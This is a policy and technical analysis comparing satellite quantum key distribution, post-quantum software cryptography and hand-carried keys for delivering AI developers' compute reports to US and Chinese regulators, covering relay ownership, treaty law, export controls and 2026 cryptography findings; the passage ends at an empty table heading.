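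In *Analysis of untrusted-node quantum key distribution from a geostationary satellite*, Liège, Lognoné and colleagues (2025) simulate untrusted-node key distribution from a satellite 35,786 km above the equator, where it stays over the same spot and can serve about a third of the planet continuously. Each link loses 50 to 65 decibels, so between one photon in 100,000 and one in 3 million gets through. If two photons had to arrive together, at best one pair in 10 billion would survive.

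Their two protocols avoid most of this penalty. In twin-field QKD, a single photon from either station is enough, and the satellite measures it in a way that doesn't reveal which station sent it. The key rate then falls with the square root of the total loss, but the stations must keep their light waves precisely in step. In mode-pairing QKD, the stations pair up pulses after the satellite has detected them, so they only need to keep their lasers' frequencies stable.

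The table compares the predicted rates with the developer's weekly need. The first row comes from an earlier study that Liège and colleagues cite, and assumes ground telescopes 2.5 metres across. All the other rows assume 1-metre telescopes.

| Method | Detectors on the satellite | Bits per second | Time to make a week's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | None needed | 1.1 | 48 hours |
| Mode-pairing | Now in development for space | 17 | 3.1 hours |
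| Mode-pairing | Moderately better | 180 | 18 minutes |
| Twin-field | Moderately better | 260 | 12 minutes |
| Mode-pairing | As good as those on the ground | 280 | 11 minutes |
| Twin-field | As good as those on the ground | 822 | 4 minutes |

Liège and colleagues present 17 bits per second as the limit of what is feasible with current detectors. That rate would be useless for video calls, but three clear hours a week would be enough for compute reports.

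These simulations are of night-time links and depend on advanced turbulence correction. With today's standard correction, twin-field QKD produced no key for any size of telescope. Cloud would reduce the yield further. *Finite-key feasibility of geostationary quantum key distribution* (Mannalath, Zapatero and Curty, 2026) uses historical cloud records to forecast annual yields across Europe, but for a satellite that its users would have to trust.

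Geography is also a problem. San Francisco and Washington could share a geostationary satellite, but none is above the horizon in both Washington and Beijing, which are about 167 degrees of longitude apart.

### A ring around the Earth

Chaudhary, Kazmi and Nötzel (2026), in *End-to-End QKD Using LEO Satellite Networks*, propose a way to share a key with the far side of the world without giving any one satellite access to it. Their design places at least ten satellites in a ring, 500 km up. Each satellite uses twin-field QKD to make a key with the satellite two places along, and the satellite between them makes the measurements.

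The developer picks a random secret and sends it around the ring under two masks. Suppose the secret is 1011. The developer shares the key 0110 with satellite 1 and 1100 with satellite 2, while satellites 1 and 3 share 1010.

| Step | Bits | Keys still hiding the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Developer sends the secret XOR both its keys | 0001 | 0110 and 1100 |
| Satellite 1 removes 0110 | 0111 | 1100 |
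| Satellite 1 adds 1010 and passes it on | 1101 | 1100 and 1010 |
| Satellite 2 removes 1100 | 0001 | 1010 |

Each satellite removes one mask and adds another, so none ever sees 1011. Two neighbours could together remove both masks, so the developer sends a second secret the other way around the ring, and the final key is the XOR of the two secrets. An attacker would then need to compromise at least four satellites, or three if one of them is directly linked to a ground station.

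In the simulations, 12 satellites in polar orbits gave two stations on opposite sides of the equator 40.2 megabits of key a day, enough for about four years of one developer's messages. With 24 satellites, the stations received 165.6 megabits a day. A ring of 24 satellites above the equator produced about 41 gigabits a day, but only stations within 10 degrees of the equator could use it.

Chaudhary and colleagues assume that all ordinary messages between satellites and stations are authentic. Their model of the link to the ground includes turbulence, absorption and pointing errors, but not cloud. They acknowledge that keeping the light waves in phase between moving satellites would be difficult and that building the ring would be expensive. A single compromised satellite could still block the service, a weakness that Zhang and colleagues regard as inherent in QKD.

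Using three or four satellites adds protection only if different people control them. A company that built and commanded the whole ring could read everything. But if two rival governments owned alternate satellites, neither would own two neighbours, so neither could remove both masks without the other's help.

### The choice for small reports

For compute reports, XORing keys from two or three satellites run by rival operators looks like the best option. It needs no new physics and works over any distance. Its main drawbacks are extra passes and slower delivery, which matter little when the messages are short and the stations can store key for a month. Threshold sharing is more useful for a service that needs keys quickly, but it gives each participating government a better chance of reading the reports.

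A geostationary satellite that only compares signals would, if built, be a good replacement for links within one region, since even its slowest predicted rate with mode-pairing is fast enough. The ring would provide far more key than is needed for this purpose, but it would require a dozen satellites.

Governments could start with two satellites, one Chinese and one European, without waiting for a third operator. Neither operator could read the reports alone, though either could cut off the supply of keys.

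## Choosing who owns and operates the relay

No country can claim outer space as its territory, but a satellite is still subject to national law, much like a merchant ship on the high seas, so it isn't neutral ground. The high seas belong to nobody either, and merchant ships there obey the law of the state whose flag they fly.

### A satellite has a nationality

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds both the United States and China. Article VI, reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Companies need authorisation and "continuing supervision" from their state, so a private operator can't be stateless.

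Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty gives "jurisdiction and control" over a satellite to the state that has it on its registry. Going into orbit doesn't change who owns the satellite. Under a later convention, only a state that launched the satellite, arranged the launch or provided the launch site can register it. If several states qualify, they have to agree on which one will register it.

Who operates a key relay matters because the satellite's control centre is on the ground, within reach of courts and intelligence agencies. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist with intelligence work, and US law lets the government compel communications companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad. Even an honest operator might have to hand over its keys and keep quiet about it.

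Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes launching states liable for damage that a space object or its parts cause to another country (ILA American Branch, *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty*, 2024). That covers a satellite that crashes into something, but probably not a stolen key, so an agreement on compute reporting would need its own rules about misusing keys.

### What China's partners controlled

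China launched Micius and Jinan-1 from its own territory for its own institutions, so no other country had a claim to register them.

| | Austrian link, 2017 | South African link, published 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Micius, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Jinan-1, from a Chinese team |
| Who commanded it | Chinese ground control | Apparently the Chinese team |
| What the partner ran | The station in Graz | The station in Stellenbosch |
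| Who had the final key | Both stations and the satellite | Both stations and the satellite |

According to Space in Africa's *South Africa and China Establish 12,900 km Quantum Satellite Link*, Yaseera Ismail of Stellenbosch University was responsible for establishing the link at the South African end, while Juan Yin led the Chinese team. Neither that account nor the published work on the Austrian link indicates that the foreign partners could send the satellite commands. They could inspect their own equipment, analyse what it recorded and refuse to use a key, but they couldn't make the satellite erase its copy.

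This did no harm, because both links had a Chinese station at one end. The Chinese scientists already had the key and were reading the messages, so they had nothing to gain from the satellite's copy. If Micius had linked Graz with Stellenbosch, its operators would have held the key to other people's messages.

### Four possible operators

Suppose the United States and China agree that each will see compute reports from the other's developers. The relay could belong to an agency of either country, a third state, an international organisation, or a consortium in which no member can act alone. The costs and times below are rough judgements.

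| Operator | Independence | Orders and sanctions | Cost | Speed | Who may inspect the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party's agency | None | Obeys its own government; the other side can cut off parts | Lowest if it already has satellites | A few years at most | Whoever its government lets in |
| Third state | Depends on its allies and suppliers | Its own law, plus pressure from both sides | One new satellite | Two to five years | Both sides, if the contract allows it |
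| International organisation | High on paper | Usually immune from national courts, but not from sanctions on its staff | A satellite plus a permanent staff | Perhaps a decade | Inspectors under agreed rules |
| Consortium | No member can act alone | Each member obeys its own government | More than an ordinary satellite | Five years or more | Every member, before launch |

A partisan operator is less of a problem than it seems. If China is entitled to read an American developer's report, it learns nothing more from the report by running the relay. But if a neutral country such as Singapore ran the satellite, it would have the key to reports it had no right to see.

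A neutral operator would still have advantages. An operator with a stake in the outcome might stop supplying keys during a dispute. A foreign government that ran the relay might also be able to read details that a developer may send only to its own regulator. Combining keys from an American and a Chinese satellite would protect those details, but either operator could still stop supplying keys. The United States also hasn't publicly flown a comparable relay, so it would have to build one or borrow one from an ally.

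If a third state runs the relay, it has to stay independent, and outsiders may not notice if it doesn't. Switzerland's reputation for neutrality helped the Swiss company Crypto AG sell cipher machines to more than 100 governments. From 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned the company, and they rigged many of the machines so that they could read customers' messages.

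Ownership can also change openly. Nexithon Technologies reports that Eagle-1, the European satellite, carries a random number generator from ID Quantique. The American firm IonQ bought a controlling stake in that Geneva company in 2025. A third state without rockets also needs someone to launch its satellite. In March 2022 Russia refused to launch 36 satellites for the London company OneWeb unless the British government sold its stake in OneWeb. OneWeb cancelled the launch, and its satellites stayed at the launch site in Kazakhstan.

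If an international organisation ran the relay, it and its participating member states would both be responsible for complying with the treaty, under the end of Article VI as the ILA American Branch gives it. An organisation can register satellites in its own name, as the European Space Agency (ESA) does. Immunity from national courts would also protect its keys better than any contract could. But states could still put pressure on its staff, who need bank accounts and visas. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, an organisation it had never joined.

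The bigger obstacle is that the present US government doesn't want such a body. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as insisting that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the president took a similar position in November.

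A public organisation may also be privatised. Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites together. It became a private company in 2001, and SES, the company leading Eagle-1, bought it in 2025. A treaty organisation that relayed keys would need a rule for destroying them if it closed or changed hands.

A smaller job might suit an international organisation better. It could inspect other people's satellites before launch, publish measurements of their lasers and act as a witness for the log, all without holding a key. The test-ban organisation in Vienna already lets host countries run many of its stations.

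### Dividing control of one satellite

A consortium of rivals would have to divide control of both the commands and the keys.

Commands are the easier part. The satellite could require a signature from every member's control centre before accepting new software or an instruction to serve a new station. Any single member could switch off the transmitter, and controllers could move the satellite to avoid debris without waiting for a vote.

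Britain and the United States had a mechanical version of this around 1960, when American Thor nuclear missiles were based in eastern England. A British officer had the key that launched the missile, and an American officer had the key that armed the warhead. Today ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, keeps its most important signing key in locked devices at two sites. Using the key requires at least three people from a group of seven drawn from different countries. Both sites are in the United States, however, so an American court could order officials to seize the devices.

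Dividing the keys is harder, because the part of the satellite that sets each pulse's polarisation must have access to the bit it is sending. Eagle-1 has a second random number generator, from the German company OHB. If a satellite XORed the outputs of two generators from rival suppliers, neither supplier could predict the result, but the processor that combined them would still handle every bit.

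It would be better to put two complete payloads on one satellite, with each side building and sealing its own. Each payload would make a separate key with the ground stations, which would XOR the keys as if they had come from two satellites. Two payloads the size of Jinan-1's would weigh 46 kg, less than a fifth of what Micius carried. This is an extrapolation, and engineers would have to stop each payload from picking up the other's stray signals. A single fault in the satellite's power supply would also disable both payloads.

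Rivals have shared space hardware before. Cospas-Sarsat, a search and rescue system that began in the 1980s, combined Soviet satellites with American weather satellites carrying Canadian and French equipment. The satellites followed common standards, so a ground station could pick up distress calls through either country's satellites. Sharing was much easier because distress calls aren't secret. On the International Space Station, each partner registers the modules it supplies and keeps jurisdiction over them. The owners of two payloads on one satellite could try to agree on a similar rule.

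Without such a rule, the state of registry would have legal control of the whole satellite. It could seize the control centre on its territory and might be able to shut down the relay. It still couldn't issue a command that required the other member's signature, as long as that member kept its signing key on its own territory.

For compute reports, two nationally owned satellites still look simpler than one shared satellite. Each country can build its own without showing the other how, and if one fails, the other can keep working. A shared satellite makes more sense if neither government wants to pay for a whole satellite.

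### What Eagle-1 suggests about the price

ESA's figure of €130 million for Eagle-1 dates from September 2022, when it awarded the contract. As Nexithon Technologies points out, nobody has published a revised figure.

If a similar satellite served ten developers for five years, it would cost €2.6 million per developer per year, or €50,000 per weekly report, before running costs. A company that can afford a frontier training run could pay this, though using two satellites would double the cost.

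Time may be a bigger concern than money. SES leads more than 20 companies on Eagle-1. The German firm Tesat is supplying the optical terminal and the QKD unit, and Austrian researchers are writing some of the software. These partners all work in friendly countries, but the launch date has still slipped four times. American and Chinese engineers who weren't allowed to see each other's designs would probably take longer.

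Smaller satellites could be cheaper and quicker. QubitCore, a payload about the size of a ten-centimetre cube from the Turkish company Qubitrium, reached orbit in March 2026 and made its first keys within weeks. Nexithon Technologies reports that it makes more than 500 256-bit keys a second. That is apparently the rate for making keys on board, and getting them to the ground is harder. Britain and Singapore also have a small joint satellite, SpeQtre, which launched in November 2025 and is now running experiments. It shows that two countries can share a quantum satellite, though these two have little reason to cheat each other.

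### Ground stations and export controls

Each developer would need a ground station, and so would both governments. Ten developers would bring the total to 12.

Developers should put their stations at their data centres or offices, to avoid a long link on the ground. Each government should put its station on its own soil, where the other government can't enter it with a warrant. A developer's home government could search the developer's station or order changes to it, so a foreign government would want the right to inspect it. Several developers could save money by sharing a station, but its staff would then have the keys of competing companies.

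Combining a Chinese satellite with Eagle-1 would make the stations more complicated. Micius encoded its bits in the polarisation of light at a wavelength of about 850 nanometres, while Eagle-1 will use about 1,565 nanometres and encode its bits in the phase difference between paired pulses. One telescope might collect both signals, but each station would need two receivers with different detectors. Nexithon Technologies expects Eagle-1 to deliver kilobits of key per second at night. Even one kilobit per second would yield 300,000 bits in a five-minute pass, which should be enough to last a developer a week.

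Exporters generally need a licence to ship this equipment abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export controls, lists equipment for quantum cryptography, and the United States and the European Union apply that list. China isn't a member, but it has put quantum cryptography equipment on its own control list. In May 2024 the US Commerce Department also placed the University of Science and Technology of China, which led the work on both Micius and Jinan-1, on its Entity List, so American suppliers have needed a licence to sell to it.

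Licences would therefore give each government another way to stop the channel. A government could delay the licence for a replacement detector for months without refusing to report. Inspections may also need licences, because showing a foreign engineer how a controlled device works can legally count as exporting the technology. An agreement would have to include standing permission for the stations, their spare parts and the inspectors.

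Alternatively, each country could build its own stations from a published specification, so that only light and documents would cross the border. The Russian station at Zvenigorod, which received keys from Micius with its own detectors, suggests this can work.

The reports might also need export permission. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Commerce Department used export rules in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. If access to a model can count as an export, a detailed account of how a company trained one might count as one too.

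### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started to set up a direct line for AI incidents, which is a different purpose from the relay's. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs after Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, describes plans for "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. Stan quotes a White House fact sheet that uses similar wording but calls the technology "super intelligence".

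Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what each side would tell the other. The talks grew out of trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first session was held during a round of economic consultations earlier in September.

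On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American plans for an AI dialogue with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct channel for serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

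The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little in writing. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account mentions neither the incident channel nor training compute.

The next day, Bessent announced a more specific agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't include this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

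When something goes wrong, a government decides whether to use the incident channel and what to reveal, so it is normal for the channel to go unused. A compute-reporting channel would instead carry a developer's signed figures on a fixed schedule, and a missing report should prompt questions. Neither the September texts nor the Shenzhen account requires anyone to disclose training compute.

The dialogue could still lead there. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information. The compute totals of models already on sale might qualify, and the governments could exchange signed copies by ordinary means.

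They would also need offices that can handle the reports. Asia Society argues that neither government has a body with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the findings. The US centre CAISI has testing arrangements with five developers, but they are voluntary, and the White House forced out the centre's new head in April 2026 after four days. China splits responsibility among many ministries and agencies, none of which clearly has the job of evaluating frontier risks.

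The two countries held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel didn't survive the change of US administration. Asia Society blames this mainly on the choice of generalist diplomats and security officials to staff the channel, since they lacked technical capacity and authority over frontier models. A key relay would need a more durable operator, because somebody has to guard the stored keys every day, including during an election.

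## Comparing satellite keys with software cryptography and couriers

If ordinary software or an official carrying a disc could replace the satellite, governments would not need to choose a relay operator. Every version of the channel needs digital signatures and a log, which the satellite doesn't provide. The satellite adds only a shared key whose secrecy doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. Several Western security agencies think this benefit isn't worth the trouble.

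### What the agencies object to

The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets the rules for protecting American classified systems. In *Quantum key distribution and quantum key cryptography*, the NSA declines to recommend QKD for those systems unless several limitations are overcome. QKD doesn't prove who is at the other end of the link. It needs special hardware, which is harder to upgrade than software. QKD networks often need trusted relays, which cost money and give insiders a chance to steal keys. The security of a real system depends on its engineering, which is hard to check. Users also have to discard keys whenever they detect too much interference, so anyone who can interfere with the link can cut off the supply of keys.

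The NSA prefers post-quantum cryptography, which is ordinary software built on problems that mathematicians think are hard even for quantum computers. The Quantum Insider's *NSA Says Quantum Key Distribution Are Currently Impractical* (2020) reports that the agency considers this software cheaper and easier to maintain than QKD, and doesn't expect to certify any QKD products. In its newest advice, from December 2026, the NSA again tells owners of classified systems to adopt post-quantum cryptography.

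Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) relaxed its position on QKD in 2020, when its guidance allowed the technology in industry and critical infrastructure. Suppliers including BT and Toshiba welcomed the change in the Quantum Communications Hub's *Community Response to the NCSC 2020 Quantum Security Technologies White Paper* (2020). The NCSC tightened its position in August 2025. In *Quantum networking technologies*, it ruled out supporting QKD for government or military use and told everyone else not to rely on it alone. The British government repeated the NCSC's refusal in June 2026, when it published Technopolis' *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026).

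The French, German, Dutch and Swedish authorities reached a similar conclusion in their joint *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*. They see only niche uses for QKD and don't consider it mature enough to be secure. They would prioritise post-quantum cryptography or "symmetric keying", in which both ends receive the same secret key in advance. The French agency ANSSI adds, in *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?*, that spending on QKD shouldn't come at the expense of defences against today's attacks, very few of which exploit weak cryptography. A spy trying to steal a compute report would probably attack the regulator's office computers before trying to break the encryption.

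### How QKD researchers reply

Some of the replies come from people with products to sell. In *Applicability of QKD* (Sych, Kodukhov and colleagues, 2023), researchers at the Swiss company Terra Quantum stress that QKD is provably secure in a way that ordinary cryptography is not. That is true of the protocol, but Micius also used a provably secure protocol, and its lasers still fired at the wrong times. HEQA Security's *Why the NIST & NSA's Stance on Quantum Cryptography is Wrong* points out that other governments, including Russia's, regard QKD as essential. This shows that the agencies' view isn't universal, but the governments that disagree with them could be mistaken.

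A better reply is that the satellite and the ground station have to authenticate each other only while they are making the key. Someone who breaks their signature scheme ten years later can't use it to impersonate the station in that earlier exchange. Encryption that relies on a hard mathematical problem has to stay unbroken for as long as the report is sensitive, because an eavesdropper can record the encrypted report now and decrypt it once the encryption is broken.

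Two of the agencies' objections are also weaker for compute reports than for general use. With a month of stored key, a developer can keep reporting while someone jams the satellite link. The NCSC accepts that QKD can work with preinstalled authentication keys, but says that those keys become difficult to distribute and manage as a system grows. Ten developers and two governments would need only a dozen such keys for each satellite.

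However, this second answer undermines the case for QKD, because if officials can deliver a short secret key to each station by hand, they can deliver a long one in the same visit.

### What post-quantum encryption would do

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key systems that have protected the internet for decades. In August 2024 the US standards body NIST published its first three replacements. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures.

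ML-KEM protects its secret with equations that are slightly wrong. In a much simplified version, using arithmetic mod 101, the regulator picks a secret number, 7, multiplies some random numbers by it, and adds a small error to each result. It then publishes the random numbers and the results with the errors added.

| Random number | Times 7 (mod 101) | Error | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
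| 20 | 39 | +1 | 40 |
| 33 | 29 | −1 | 28 |
| 58 | 2 | +1 | 3 |

To send one bit, the developer adds up a random selection of rows. The first and third rows, for example, add up to 78 and 43. To send a 0, the developer sends those two numbers. To send a 1, it adds 50 to the second number and sends 78 and 93. The regulator subtracts 7 × 78 from the second number and gets 2 for a 0 or 52 for a 1, so it can tell them apart despite the errors.

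The errors prevent anyone from working out the secret number by simple algebra, so an outsider has to search for it. Searching is easy with only 101 possibilities, but ML-KEM-768, the middle of three strengths, has 768 secret numbers. Its designers arrange them in blocks of 256 with a regular structure, which makes keys shorter and calculations faster. Mathematicians call such arrangements structured lattices.

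The developer would use ML-KEM to send the regulator a random 256-bit key and then encrypt the report with AES. No satellite or third party would hold a copy of the key. The developer would need to know that the regulator's public key is genuine, but it already needs a trusted list of public keys to check signatures.

### Signatures and their sizes

Post-quantum signatures are much longer than the ones they replace. The sizes below come from the published standards, except for Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme included for comparison.

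| Scheme | What it relies on | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curves | 32 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-65 | Structured lattices | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signature | Hashes | 32 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA, highest security | Hashes | 64 | 29,792 or more |

Ivezic reports that the NCSC recommends ML-KEM-768 and ML-DSA-65 for most purposes. A channel for reporting compute can use the strongest versions, because its messages would still be small. A 10-kilobyte report, an ML-DSA-87 signature and the 1,568 bytes that ML-KEM-1024 needs to deliver a key total about 16 kilobytes, less than many emails.

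These signature lengths matter more if the developer encrypts with a one-time pad. The developer should encrypt the signature as well as the report, because an outsider could otherwise use the signature to test guesses about the report. An ML-DSA-87 signature would add about 37,000 bits to the 190,000 bits of key the developer uses each week. The highest-security SLH-DSA signature would more than double that weekly use.

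SLH-DSA is slow and its signatures are large, but it suits a record that has to last because it relies only on hash functions, as the log itself does. If someone broke those hash functions, the log would fail no matter which signature scheme the developer had used.

Both signature standards normally add fresh random data to each signature, so a dishonest device could hide messages in its signatures, as Simmons found with older schemes. The standards also allow a version without the random data, but a reader can't tell from a signature which version the device used.

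### What AI systems found in 2026

The security of software cryptography depends on certain problems staying hard to solve, and researchers have started using AI to test them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that greatly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. It also described a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling. Neither attack affected systems in use.

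On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, the kind used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack has an advantage only when the structured blocks are extremely large. The blocks in ML-KEM and ML-DSA have 256 numbers, and the stronger versions use more blocks instead of bigger ones.

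The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the weakest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Even older attacks, which need far fewer operations, are far out of reach. But the group expects someone to improve the new attack soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will matter in practice. It advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, combine schemes built on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace.

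A separate set of discoveries caused more alarm. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately told them of weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The agencies' joint statement, quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, describes no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

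In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods, and they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

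Neither the agencies nor the companies have said which schemes are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look for those curves in their systems but still accepted RSA and a larger curve as stopgaps. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA already preferred the same stopgaps in earlier guidance and would probably have listed them without any new attack. A compute channel has no old equipment to support, so its designers can use post-quantum schemes from the first day without settling which older schemes are weak.

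### The reported request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinates with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The companies' statement two days later announced no pause. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a later Reuters report that the NSA had already imposed a shutdown and proposed rules for future research. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports that it had requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

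Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues in her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, a connection disclosed in the article, but her argument is still convincing because the flaws are in mathematics that anyone can study.

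The secrecy creates a problem for compute reporting that public discussion has mostly overlooked. Two of the companies that would send compute reports now know unpublished ways to attack widely used cryptography. The US government also knows about the weaknesses, while China's government presumably hasn't been briefed. If the US proposed a software-only channel, Chinese officials could reasonably wonder what other weaknesses American laboratories had found. Keys that don't depend on mathematical problems would avoid this suspicion, at least for encryption.

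AI may also eventually defeat every form of public-key encryption. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, considers this a real risk because the systems depend on unproven assumptions. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quotes, is more hopeful. He thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing its new standards. His exception is if all the hard problems fail or "we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where public-key encryption is impossible.

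Minicrypt is the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a hypothetical world in which ordinary ciphers, hashes and hash-based signatures work but public-key encryption is impossible. In that world, a developer could still sign its report with SLH-DSA and encrypt it with AES. But it couldn't agree on a key with the regulator over an open line, so somebody would have to deliver one. Satellites and couriers would therefore be far more valuable than they are today.

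### Secrecy can't be repaired later

The developer needs its report to stay secret as long as a competitor could learn from it. Five years may be enough for the training recipe, because methods change quickly. The location and layout of a data centre may stay sensitive as long as the building is in use. Ten years seems a reasonable target for the whole report.

The NSA warned in its December release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Changing the encryption scheme doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. If a report has to stay secret for ten years and replacing a weak scheme takes one year, the scheme has to remain unbroken for 11 years, because the last report sent before the replacement must stay secret for another ten.

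A report's signature might have to stay secure for even longer. Suppose a whistleblower reveals in 2045 that a developer lied in a 2027 report. If anyone can forge 2027 signatures by then, the developer can claim that someone else forged the report.

Proof that a report is authentic can be renewed, unlike the secrecy of a message. In 2035, for example, while the old signature scheme still worked, the log's operator could hash all the earlier reports with their signatures, and the witnesses could sign the result with a newer scheme. Someone who learned to forge the old signatures in 2040 couldn't insert a forgery into the record signed in 2035. The operator and witnesses would have to renew the record before the old scheme failed. Unpublished attacks make it harder to judge when that will happen, but renewing the record every few years would cost almost nothing.

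### Carrying the key by hand

Moscow and Washington faced a similar choice when they set up their hotline in 1963. They encrypted its teleprinter messages with one-time tapes. Each country made the tapes for its own messages and delivered copies through its embassy in the other capital. Neither had to show the other any secret encryption technology.

A modern one-terabyte drive can hold 8 × 10^12 bits of key. At 190,000 bits a week, that would last one developer about 42 million weeks, or 800,000 years. Ten years of key would take up only about 12 megabytes, which fits easily on a compact disc. The developer would need the drive's extra capacity only if it had to send raw logs.

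An inspector from the regulator could visit the data centre with a random number generator, and the developer could provide another. They would XOR the two outputs to make a key, so that neither side had to trust the other's generator. The developer would keep one copy of the key, and the inspector would take another to the regulator in a sealed bag. The foreign government would send its own inspector to make a separate key, and the developer would encrypt a copy of its report for each reader.

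No third party gets the key under this arrangement. The courier works for the government that will read the reports, so copying the disc for that government would give it nothing it wasn't already entitled to see. The courier could still do harm by selling a copy to a competitor. Officials could send the foreign government's copy in a diplomatic bag, which international law forbids the host country to open.

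QKD was designed to reveal eavesdropping, but someone who copies a courier's disc on the way may leave no trace on it, so detection depends on the seals on the bag. A thief would also get the whole supply of key at once, including the key for reports that the developer hasn't written yet.

Smaller deliveries would limit the damage. Three months of key is about 310 kilobytes, and inspectors could bring a new batch each quarter and destroy what was left of the old one. They could also send two discs by different routes and XOR the keys, as with keys from rival satellites. But if the two countries quarrelled and stopped issuing visas, the key would run out within three months, whereas a ten-year supply would outlast most quarrels.

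The disc could carry malicious software. A developer should read it on an isolated machine that accepts only a file of the expected size, and avoid USB drives because they contain small computers.

If two governments each visited ten developers four times a year, they would make 80 trips. At an assumed $5,000 per trip, this would cost $400,000 a year. A satellite at Eagle-1's price, spread over five years, would cost €26 million a year before running costs. The trips would cost even less if inspectors were already visiting to count chips and check seals.

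### Combining a courier with software

The reports may not need a one-time pad. The inspector could instead deliver a single 256-bit secret, which fits on a card as 64 hexadecimal characters. For each report, the developer would hash this secret together with a fresh key from ML-KEM and use the result as an AES key.

An outsider would then need both the courier's secret and a way to break ML-KEM, or else a way to break AES. This fits the Cryptography Incident Review Group's advice to combine schemes with different foundations. The courier's secret still protects the reports if AI defeats structured lattices, and ML-KEM still protects them if a thief copies the card. No known attack comes close to breaking full AES-256, though nobody has proved that a better attack doesn't exist.

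This also makes frequent visits less important. Inspectors could replace the card once a year, and a few cancelled visits would do little harm.

A satellite could supply the second secret instead, which would be useful if the governments refused to admit each other's couriers but allowed ground stations. That combination would be odd, because a foreign government would want to inspect the developer's ground station anyway. The case for satellites is stronger for a large network with many users and frequent key changes, where couriers would have to travel constantly.

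### What each option requires people to trust

With software alone, the developer has to trust the mathematics and the program that implements it. With a courier, it has to trust the person, the seals and the way both offices store the key. With a satellite, it has to trust the operator, the builders, the lasers and a ground station at each end, and still guard the stored key. In every case it also has to trust the regulator's computers, because they decrypt the report.

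The table assumes that the developer signs every report with a post-quantum scheme and registers it in a log with independent witnesses.

| Way of protecting the report | Secrecy from outsiders | Integrity | Proof to third parties | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
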